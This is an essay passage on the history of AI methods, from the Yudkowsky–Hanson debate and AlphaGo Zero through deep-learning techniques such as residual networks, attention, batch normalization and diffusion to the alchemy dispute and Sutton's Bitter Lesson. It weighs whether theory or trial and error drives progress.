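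Yudkowsky and Steinhardt were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky pointed out that having a theoretical justification for a method isn't the same as seeing what a particular trained system is doing. He gave the example of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. A person can read a single tree, but not easily a combination of hundreds. Steinhardt replied that even one tree can be unreadable if each question concerns a weighted sum of many measurements. He also said that engineers have to understand a system somewhat to debug it, and Yudkowsky accepted that most of the pressure to make systems transparent came from debugging.

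Steinhardt's description fits the earlier history of search better. Hart had a proof for A* before the method was widely used, and McCarthy had a reason for using alpha-beta before anyone showed that it never changed the answer. But Yudkowsky was right that neither kind of theory would let someone interpret a large trained network.

Yudkowsky was less well informed about which methods were succeeding. He said neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". A neural network had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin a year earlier. Yudkowsky mentioned deep belief networks, which researchers built one layer at a time, with a probabilistic model for each. He thought these were much less mysterious than the older networks, but Steinhardt called them new branding for the same thing. Within a few years, most researchers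 had dropped the layer-by-layer method and gone back to training whole networks with gradient descent.

Karnofsky said that people would have to solve the philosophical problems of safe AI, but that they would do it better by experimenting with more advanced systems later than by relying on pure theory. This is close to Harris's thesis, applied to safety. In MIRI's summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky replies that AI may develop too fast for people to use what they learn from those systems. Even if insight generally comes from engineering examples, some examples could be too dangerous to learn from.

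### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its predecessor had started by learning from games between strong human players, and it used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and began with only the rules. It improved by repeating three steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it looks ahead, using the network to decide which continuations to examine, and so usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
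2. It stores each position with the results of the search and the eventual winner of the game.
3. It trains the network to predict both, which makes the next round of searching better.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called this evidence for his side. Hanson had expected the accumulated knowledge of human experts to matter greatly, but DeepMind discarded centuries of that knowledge and the program improved. Hanson had also expected progress to need components from many companies, but one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky said he had lost money betting against such fast progress,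 because reality was more extreme than his position.

Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He had claimed only that such tools wouldn't be enough, because most useful software combines many of them in complicated ways, and not that people had already found them all. After an earlier advance in Go, he had similarly written in *How Different AGI Software* that most innovation comes in many small lumps, from detailed practice.

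Hanson was right that a game with exact rules is a special case. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. A person who played three games a day for seventy years would finish about 77,000, so the program had more than sixty lifetimes of practice. It could play that many games only because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which isn't possible for medicine or running a company. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and asked people to write down their assumption that real-world knowledge is hard for an AI to acquire, then watch whether it failed.

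But Hanson's reply also made his view difficult to test. If every success in a narrow field is just another tool, only a very broad system could be evidence against it, and by then the debate would be nearly over. He was more specific in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind.

AlphaGo Zero's history supports Harris at least as well as Yudkowsky. Samuel's checkers program had already learned from its own look-ahead. DeepMind's engineers had a working program that used human games before they found out how much of that program they could remove. They also borrowed a network design, the residual network, that Microsoft researchers had published in 2015.

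### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since today's leading systems can do far more than it can without importing its knowledge. He also expected AI to arrive before emulations of human brains, while Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. AI is now much closer than emulations are.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. In 2008 Yudkowsky had concluded from the variety of AI architectures that improvements to one would be hard to transfer to another. Most leading models now use versions of the same architecture, and an improvement published by one group can help many others. Learned content is harder to trade, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also sides with Hanson on whether it can be shared, because engineers can connect a language model to an image model and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Commenters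 objected that averaging generally works only for networks with a common starting point, and that companies still train most large models from scratch.

Yudkowsky was badly wrong about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the following decade much better.

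Neither man predicted how the argument about content would turn out. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson was right that an AI would need to inherit what people already knew. But instead of entering this knowledge piece by piece, as Cyc's staff did, engineers feed mostly raw text into a fairly simple general architecture. In 2008 Hanson had called reaching human-level intelligence by such a method "pure fantasy".

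Yudkowsky has since claimed that models such as GPT-3 vindicate him, because a simple design turned out to work across many subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post. The LessWrong reviewer searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate and couldn't find a clear prediction that this would happen. Yudkowsky had said that a few insights would be enough, which isn't the same as saying the resulting system would be simple.

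His description of the field in 2013 has held up better. Companies did build and sell working neural networks before anyone could explain what was happening inside them. Researchers have since learned to interpret some of what the networks do, mostly by studying existing models, as Karnofsky had recommended.

Harris's forecast did well for driverless cars. Thrun started Google's project, which became Waymo and began offering the public rides without a driver in 2020, after years of the sort of work Harris had admired. But the systems that came closest to general ability were neural networks trained on text, which Harris, like the others, did not foresee. In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that the word "Neural" was "just a fossil" in the name of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, whose papers he recommended.

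## 2012 to 2026: Deep learning between theory and trial and error

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that neural networks had lost, just after they had begun the run of successes that made them the standard method in AI. This work is called deep learning because the networks have many layers. Its history also bears on Yudkowsky's disagreement with Steinhardt, who thought that researchers find methods and the reasons for them together. Some of the main techniques came from analysing a failure, as Harris would have expected. Others worked before anyone could explain them, and a few came from theory.

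### Backpropagation

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Backpropagation calculates these effects for all the weights with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Measuring them by changing one weight at a time would take a million runs per training step in a network with a million weights.

Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a unit in the first layer rises twice as fast as one of its weights, a unit in the second layer rises half as fast as the first unit, and the loss rises three times as fast as the second unit. The loss then rises 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 times as fast as the weight. Early layers affect the loss only through later ones, so the program starts at the loss and works back, reusing the rates it has already calculated.

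David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular in 1986, but others had found it earlier while working on practical problems other than machine learning. Henry Kelley, an engineer at an aircraft company, used a similar backward calculation in 1960 to improve flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published a general version in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in a long computation.

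### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

Multiplying many rates together can make the gradient far too small or far too large. Most early networks passed each weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, each layer therefore shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its size or less. After 20 layers, less than one part in a trillion remains, so the early layers hardly learn. Larger weights can compensate, but if they raise the factor to 1.5 per layer, the gradient grows more than 3,000-fold over 20 layers.

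The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and use the same weights at each word to update a running summary. In training, a network that reads 100 words is like one with 100 layers. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked out in his diploma thesis why these networks couldn't learn connections between distant events. Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994.

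Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory or LSTM. It gives the network memory cells that change mainly by addition:

new content = f × old content + i × candidate

The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. f controls how much of the old content the cell keeps, and i controls how much of the candidate it adds. The 1997 version had no f, so the cell kept all its old content and the gradient passed back along it unchanged. Schmidhuber's group added f a few years later so that a cell could clear itself. If f stays at 0.99, about 37 percent of the gradient remains after 100 steps along the cell, while a factor of 0.25 at each step would leave about one part in 10⁶⁰.

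This is very close to what Harris described. Hochreiter's analysis needed only centuries-old calculus, but people had little reason to do it until they had built recurrent networks and seen them fail.

### Residual networks

By 2015, better starting weights and normalising each layer's values had largely dealt with vanishing gradients in image networks. He, Zhang and colleagues then reported a different problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and counted how often the networks' first guess was wrong on photographs outside the training set.

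| Layers | Error of plain network | Error with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer plain network did worse than the 18-layer one. It made more errors even on the training examples, so the cause wasn't overfitting, which means learning accidental features of those examples. The deeper network could have done exactly as well as the shallower one if the 18 trained layers were copied into it and the other 16 were set to pass their input through unchanged. Weights that good therefore existed, but gradient descent was failing to find them.

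He and his colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that ordinary layers have difficulty learning to leave their input alone. They added a shortcut around every two or three layers, so that a block with input x returns

y = x + F(x)

where F is whatever the layers inside calculate. To leave x alone, the layers now need only return zero. The shortcuts add no weights and almost no computation. With them, the group trained networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of several won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57 percent, counting an answer as right if it was among the network's first five guesses.

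"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) showed that very deep plain networks, which lack shortcut connections, were hard to train, but it didn't establish why. The researchers doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because they had measured the gradients in the plain networks and found them healthy in size. They guessed that deep plain networks might learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for later study. Other researchers had put LSTM-style gates on shortcuts at about the same time, and programs for solving the equations of physics had long gained speed by reformulating problems in terms of residuals. Residual learning therefore had several practical precedents, and its inventors could use it without a theory.

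### Attention and the transformer

Translation provides the clearest case of a failure leading to a fix. In 2014 several groups were replacing the many separate parts of statistical translation systems with a single neural network. The network's encoder compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and its decoder generated the translation from those numbers alone.

In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) investigated where this approach failed. Their network did fairly well on short sentences but much worse on long ones, while a conventional system called Moses did not show the same decline. One test sentence was about the difficulty of giving people access to licensed marijuana while keeping the businesses away from schools. The network's French version was about children's rights within a blood-collection company.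 The researchers suspected that the fixed set of numbers was too small for a long sentence, so the network dropped some topics to keep others.

*Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) describes a way to avoid the problem by cutting each sentence into short clauses that the network could translate confidently. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio instead removed the bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). All three had also worked on the study of the failure, which appeared in the same month.

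Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each word of the original. Before writing each new word, the decoder does the following:

1. It gives every original word a score for how relevant it is at that point. A small network, trained along with the rest, calculates the scores.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
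3. It averages the words' lists of numbers using these weights, and uses the result to choose the next word.

This technique, called attention, resembles IBM's method of inferring which words correspond, except that a word can draw on several others at once. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", for example, the network has to use "man" to select the right French word for "the". The group measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 based on how many short runs of words match a human translation.

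| System | All sentences | Sentences with no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of numbers | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, trained for longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The version with attention showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words also beat the old design trained on sentences of up to 50. These results support the diagnosis well, because the improvement appeared on long sentences, as would be expected if the diagnosis were right.

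Recurrent networks are slow to train because they can't process the tenth word of a text until they have processed the ninth, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which drops recurrence and relies on attention throughout. It compares each word with every word in the text, including itself. A 100-word text needs 10,000 comparisons in each round, but a chip can do them at the same time. The network also receives information about each word's position, since the comparisons alone don't take word order into account.

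The transformer's designers used a little theory. The transformer compares words by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. If the entries are random and of typical size 1, the total for lists of d entries is typically about √d. Large totals would put nearly all the weight on one word and leave almost no gradient, so the designers divided the totals by √d. The rest of the transformer includes several earlier inventions, such as residual shortcuts around every part. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of compute.

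### A success that theory hadn't predicted

In 2012, the year before Yudkowsky's remark, a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it from the University of Toronto. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

Most of AlexNet's parts were old. Networks that slide the same small pattern detector across an image date from around 1980, and banks used Yann LeCun's versions to read cheques in the 1990s. AlexNet was much larger than these networks, with 60 million parameters, and ran on two graphics chips. It replaced the sigmoid with a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its slope is 1 for every positive input. The analysis of vanishing gradients helps explain why this makes training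 faster.

That analysis doesn't explain why the network did well on new photographs. AlexNet had about 50 parameters for every training image, and the guarantees that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved are useless for such a flexible class of rules. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that standard networks still learned them almost perfectly, which was possible only by memorising them. Such networks could have memorised the real labels too, so their success on new images must depend on something the old theory left out, such as the data or which of the many possible solutions gradient descent finds. In this case the working system came before the theory and led theorists to look for a new question.

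### Batch normalization and its first explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization in 2015 with an explanation that turned out to be wrong. Training programs usually process examples in batches, and the method adjusts each unit's values across the batch so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. If a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples, the average is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies them by one learned number and adds another. With this method, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image network in one fourteenth of the training steps.

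Each layer of a deep network has to learn from the output of the layers before it, which keeps changing because those layers are learning too. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change internal covariate shift and designed batch normalization to reduce it. But *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that they didn't define the shift precisely, which made their explanation hard to test. It also points out that people had known since the 1990s that normalizing a network's inputs helps.

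In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they put the shift back by training an image network with batch normalization and adding random noise, whose average and spread changed at every step, to the normalized values. The later layers had to learn from less stable inputs than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the same network without noise, and much better than the unnormalized one. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

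Because the average and spread may be the wrong things to measure, the group's second test defined the shift as how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than those without it. The difference was most striking in a simplified 25-layer network, where the version without batch normalization had almost no shift but trained far worse.

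Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient at one point better predicts the gradient nearby. Training can then take larger steps with less risk of an unexpected change in the loss. They measured this effect and proved a version of it under certain conditions. Other kinds of normalization gave similar gains even though they made the inputs less stable, which is also evidence against the original explanation.

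Ioffe and Szegedy's idea was still useful because it led them to try batch normalization. This fits Steinhardt's description of how researchers work. But a false reason can lead to a good method, and people built on this one for three years without finding out that the reason behind it was false. One result was residual networks, in which He and colleagues used batch normalization throughout and partly relied on it to rule out vanishing gradients.

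### Divine benevolence

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, didn't offer an explanation at all. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the part of the transformer that processes each word separately. The usual version takes weighted sums and applies a simple function φ to them. The gated version calculates a second set of weighted sums and multiplies the two together:

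output = (Px) × φ(Wx)

where P and W are tables of weights and the multiplication is entry by entry. It scored better on several language tests. Shazeer concluded, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Many leading open language models now use one of these variants.

Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered a partial explanation, based on two-layer networks in a simplified setting where the mathematics is tractable. In this setting, training splits into separate components, each learned at its own rate, and the condition number κ is the fastest rate divided by the slowest. In the worst case, each step of gradient descent reduces the loss by a fraction 1/κ. Cutting the loss a hundredfold then takes about 460 steps if κ is 100, but about 44 if κ is 10.

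Lyu and colleagues showed that gating lowers κ. For n random training examples with d numbers each, and n larger than d, κ grows roughly as n/d without gating and as n/d² with it. Multiplying by a second weighted sum makes different examples less alike for the purposes of training, so the network's answer to one can be adjusted without disturbing the others. In tests on larger models, including the language model GPT-2, gating sped up learning but hardly changed the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The theory explains two-layer networks at the start of training well. The experiments are encouraging, but it is still a guess that the same thing happens in a model with a hundred layers.

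### How little of the engineering carried over

These examples are all successes, so they make trial and error look more reliable than it is. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the many published improvements to the transformer carried over to a different codebase and other tasks. They rebuilt dozens of variants in one codebase at Google and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and tested each variant on predicting text, understanding language, summarising, answering questions and translating.

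Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly of three kinds. Some were small, such as Shazeer's gates or a simpler form of normalization. Some made the model slower or gave it many more parameters. Others had been developed in the same Google software the group used for its tests, which suggests that their benefits depended on details nobody had written down.

The group considered other explanations. They might have made mistakes in rebuilding the variants, so they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct. Each variant might also have needed its own training settings, so the group tried 25 configurations of one promising design, the Universal Transformer. This reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They did this for only one design, but argued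 that a really useful change shouldn't need such careful tuning, and that if settings were the problem, more of the variants should have happened to do well with the settings used.

The study complicates Harris's picture. Like the flour in his garage, accumulated results can reveal an outline only if they reflect something real, and many published results seem to have reflected the peculiarities of one laboratory's software. Methods with a plausible rationale could also fail. One variant added extra connections to help gradients flow, which seems sensible given the history of the LSTM, but it lowered the language understanding score from about 72 to 54. Shazeer's unexplained gates raised the score from the same baseline to about 76.

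### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, began with a method that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley published in 2015. They based it on non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the branch of physics that studies systems that are still changing, such as ink spreading through water. They gradually destroyed images and trained a network to reverse the process.

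Each step of the destruction shrinks every number in the image slightly and adds a little random noise:

xₜ = √(1 − β) × xₜ₋₁ + √β × noise

If β is 0.01, a thousand steps multiply the original image by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 percent, leaving almost pure noise. Reversing all the steps at once would be hopeless, because countless images could have led to the same noise. But mathematicians had shown that if each step is small enough, its reversal is also a small shift plus a little bell-shaped noise. The network therefore only has to estimate the shift. To make a new image, the program starts with random noise and applies the network repeatedly.

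The inventors did have a practical problem in mind. Probability models flexible enough to describe images usually required sums over far too many possibilities, while models that people could calculate with were too simple. But the solution came from physics rather than from examining why a particular image generator had failed, so this is a fair counterexample to Harris.

The first images were small and blurry, and for five years few people paid attention. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley produced much better ones by training the network to predict the noise. They used an architecture that other researchers had developed for medical images. The theory prescribed a weight for each step in the loss, but they got better images by ignoring those weights. The idea came from theory, but making it good enough to use took engineering that partly departed from the theory.

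### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. They usually choose by trying several values, but the largest models are too expensive to train more than once, and the best learning rate for a small network is often wrong for a large one.

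A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each of size about 1. If the starting weights are random, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and weights of size 1/√n keep the total's size near 1. The changes made by training don't cancel this way, because gradient descent pushes the weights in directions that match the inputs. If a common training method moves each weight by 0.001, the total can change by 0.1 when n is 100 and by 10 when n is 10,000. The second change would be about ten times the size of the original total. The learning rate for such a layer should therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n.

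Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for every part of a network by analysing what happens as its width goes to infinity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, apart from choices that make training blow up or have no effect, there are only two kinds of behaviour. In the "lazy" kind, the network's final answers change but its internal features hardly do. In the "rich" kind, the features adapt to the data. Real networks depend on learning features, so engineers should choose the rules that lead to the rich kind. Yang called these rules the maximal update parameterization.

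Under the scaling rules called maximal update parametrization, the best learning rate for a transformer stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. In 2022 Yang's group tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The resulting model outperformed the published version, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much compute as the training.

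This is probably the best example of deep learning engineers finding out something new from theory. But theorists had used evidence from practice to correct the theory as they developed it. The first successful theory of infinitely wide networks, from 2018, described the lazy kind, and theorists looked for another limit because real networks plainly did learn features. Simon and colleagues also point out that the theory doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at the widths people use.

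### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, and Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, received an award at the main machine learning conference for a paper from ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, his charge was that researchers didn't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and had no rigorous way to choose between them. One of his examples was batch normalization.

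LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied within days. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. His argument had three steps:

1. Working devices have almost always come before the theory of them. He listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer.
2. There is a reason for this order. Theorists naturally prefer simple phenomena, and they take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.
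3. Insisting on theory first is therefore harmful. Neural networks came with no guarantee that training would find a good solution, and he blamed this attitude for researchers abandoning them for more than ten years. He compared it to looking for lost car keys under a street light when one knows they are somewhere else.

The history in the first step is partly right. Radio and telegraphy did lead to Shannon's theory, but Turing's theory came before electronic computers, and Cayley understood lift a century before the Wright brothers flew. The third step is plausible but hard to check. Support vector machines had theoretical guarantees that neural networks lacked, but they also did very well on the small datasets available around 2000, so researchers had practical reasons to prefer them too.

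LeCun was also answering a stronger claim than the one Rahimi and Recht meant to make. They explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they meant better experiments more than better theorems. They wanted researchers to isolate one cause at a time, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a test score went up. They didn't want to slow down invention, and Rahimi had accidentally left out a sentence saying that batch normalization works amazingly well. They had to withdraw one piece of evidence, a story about a change in rounding that ruined a network, because the cause was an ordinary bug in which a setting of 0.999 was rounded up to 1 and made the program divide by zero.

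According to the addendum, networks and training methods have adapted to each other. Engineers adjust a network until gradient descent can train it, so a better training method may do worse on that network. If so, a technique's success is weak evidence that it would work in a field with a different history. The later study of transformer changes suggests this concern was justified.

Santurkar and colleagues' work on batch normalization, published the following year, was the kind of experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for, and it needed no general theory of deep learning. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy with cryptography as it was before Shannon's work and the invention of public-key methods in the 1970s. This comparison supports Rahimi more than the one with the steam engine does, because old ciphers also seemed to work until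 someone broke them.

### Watt and Carnot

LeCun wrote that Rahimi's complaint was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. The actual history of the steam engine supports Harris's view more than Rahimi's or LeCun's.

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful piston steam engine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed in cold water, so that the steam condensed and air pressure pushed the piston down. The engine came before thermodynamics, and nobody had a theory of heat engines, but some of the relevant science already existed. Over the previous seventy years, natural philosophers had discovered that air has weight and that a vacuum can do work, and one of them, Denis Papin, had tried a small piston of this sort in 1690. It is uncertain how much Newcomen knew of this.

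Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine in the winter of 1763 when he noticed how much steam it used. He measured the steam and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after each spray of cold water. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. The resulting engines needed well under half as much coal as Newcomen's. Watt had no general theory, but he was rigorous in Rahimi and Recht's terms because he found the source of the waste by careful measurement before he fixed it, which makes him a poor example for their opponents to cite.

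Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published his theory in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen. He complained that people were still trying to improve steam engines almost by chance. Engineers disagreed about whether higher pressures would keep helping and whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam, and Carnot asked whether there was any limit to the work one could get from heat. His answer was that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In its modern form, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

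1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, this is 1 − 313/423, or 26 percent, whatever the working substance. Carnot argued that an engine that beat the limit could drive an ideal engine in reverse, which would put all the heat back and leave some work over for nothing.

This is almost exactly Harris's thesis. A century of building engines, good and bad, had raised the question, and engineers learned from Carnot's negative answer which improvements to stop looking for. But Carnot also depended on an analogy with water wheels, which his father had studied, and, like Ioffe and Szegedy, he got a good result from a partly false idea. He believed that heat is a fluid that never gets used up, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had to repair the theory around 1850.

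The theory was slow to change practice. Few engineers read Carnot's book, and steam engines went on improving without it. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel, who had learned thermodynamics as a student in Munich, set out to build an engine that came close to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up much of his original design, but by 1897 his engine turned about 26 percent of the fuel's energy into work, far more than ordinary steam engines did. LeCun was right that practice can come long before theory. But the analogy does not support the idea that theory can wait indefinitely without harm, since engineers spent decades on improvements that Carnot's reasoning could have guided.

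### The state of the theory in 2026

Simon and colleagues also compare deep learning to steam engines, and think it is now getting a theory as steam engines got thermodynamics. They propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that would predict the overall course of training rather than how each weight changes. As evidence, they point to simplified networks that can be solved exactly, the study of infinitely large networks, the understanding of training settings, regularities that hold across many networks, and similarities between networks of different designs.

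One of the regularities shows how such a theory can develop. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, ½ax², gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x, the distance from the bottom, by 1 − ηa at each step. If η is 0.1 and the curvature a is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it than the last. If a is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands farther away. The boundary is a = 2/η, or 20 in this example. Textbooks therefore advised keeping the curvature below this value.

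In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature during the training of real networks, using all the data at each step. The curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the loss kept falling. Other theorists later explained why training doesn't diverge. When the weights start to overshoot, the resulting swings push them towards flatter regions. By 2025 Cohen's group could predict the path of the weights closely in experiments, but nobody yet has a good explanation for why the curvature rises. The practice came first and worked despite the textbook's advice, and the measurement and then the theory followed, which is the order Harris would expect.

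Different neural networks can be surprisingly similar. Diffusion models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same noise. Language models and image models also seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, though the measured similarity depends heavily on the method of comparison. If these findings hold up, a theory of deep learning might not need to deal with every design separately.

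Simon and colleagues are deep learning theorists and may be somewhat optimistic about the field, but almost a decade after Rahimi's speech they write that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". They can't yet say exactly what a "feature" is, or why the training methods that work best for language models beat simpler ones. It is also unclear whether networks tend toward simple solutions in some precise sense, such as low Kolmogorov complexity.

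In April 2026, Simon and colleagues answered several objections to the pursuit of a theory of deep learning. One objection is that people have tried for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues replied that the most interesting phenomena appeared only recently, and that experiments on networks are unusually easy because researchers can record every weight at every step. Another objection is that large language models are too complicated, but they replied that partial theories already help, as the rules for learning rates do. A third is that AI will understand itself before people do. They thought that expert humans would remain part of the work. The proofs of Valiant's conjecture in November 2026 strengthened this last objection, although Valiant had stated exactly what to prove, and the theory of deep learning still lacks many of its definitions.

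They also name a test that would be hard to pass by luck. The loss of a large model falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute increase, and engineers find the curve's steepness by fitting it to trained models. A real theory should be able to calculate the steepness in advance from the data and the network's design. No current theory can do this reliably for realistic models.

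## 2019 to 2026: Computing power as a rival explanation, and the measured shares

While deep learning researchers argued over theory and trial and error, Richard Sutton made the case that computing power had mattered more than either. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew one main conclusion from 70 years of AI research, which is that general methods that use a lot of computation win in the end by a large margin. He argued roughly as follows:

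1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more than the length of a typical research project.
2. Building in what people know about a subject helps at first. Later, progress levels off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
3. Search and learning keep improving as computation increases, seemingly without limit.
4. Researchers should therefore build in only methods for finding knowledge, and let the machine find the knowledge.

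Sutton called the lesson bitter because the winning methods were usually ones that experts in the subject had disliked. He accepted that people could in principle combine their own knowledge with more computation, but he thought that in practice working on one took time away from the other.

He credited compute together with two families of methods, search and learning, rather than compute alone. He said little about how people find the good methods within each family, which is mostly what Harris's thesis is about.

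### Objections to the premises

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has grown by only about 30 percent a year. The remaining factor of about 3.8 a year comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Falling prices made this affordable, but the spending also depended on a belief that it would be worthwhile.

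Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within a week in a post called "A Better Lesson". He also doubted that chips would keep improving at the old rate, but his main objection was to the second premise. He argued that supposedly general methods contain a lot of human design. His best example was the convolutional network, the type that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and a layer that connected every pixel to each of 50,176 units would need about 2.5 billion weights. A convolutional layer instead slides a small detector across the picture, and a detector that covers three by three pixels needs nine weights. People designed the layer this way because they knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

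Sutton himself had named convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still build in. In 2020 Google researchers applied a transformer to image patches, with no convolution across the picture. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when both learned from about a million images, and better when they learned from 300 million. So the built-in knowledge helped with the smaller dataset and mattered less with the larger one, as Sutton would have predicted. But people also designed the transformer, and Brooks's broader point was that one should count all the ingenuity a solution requires, including the work of designing the network and preparing its data.

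The third premise is true only of some kinds of search and learning. When He and colleagues made a plain image network deeper, it used more compute but performed worse until they added shortcut connections. Researchers have to find a learning method that scales before they can scale it, and finding one may take an insight.

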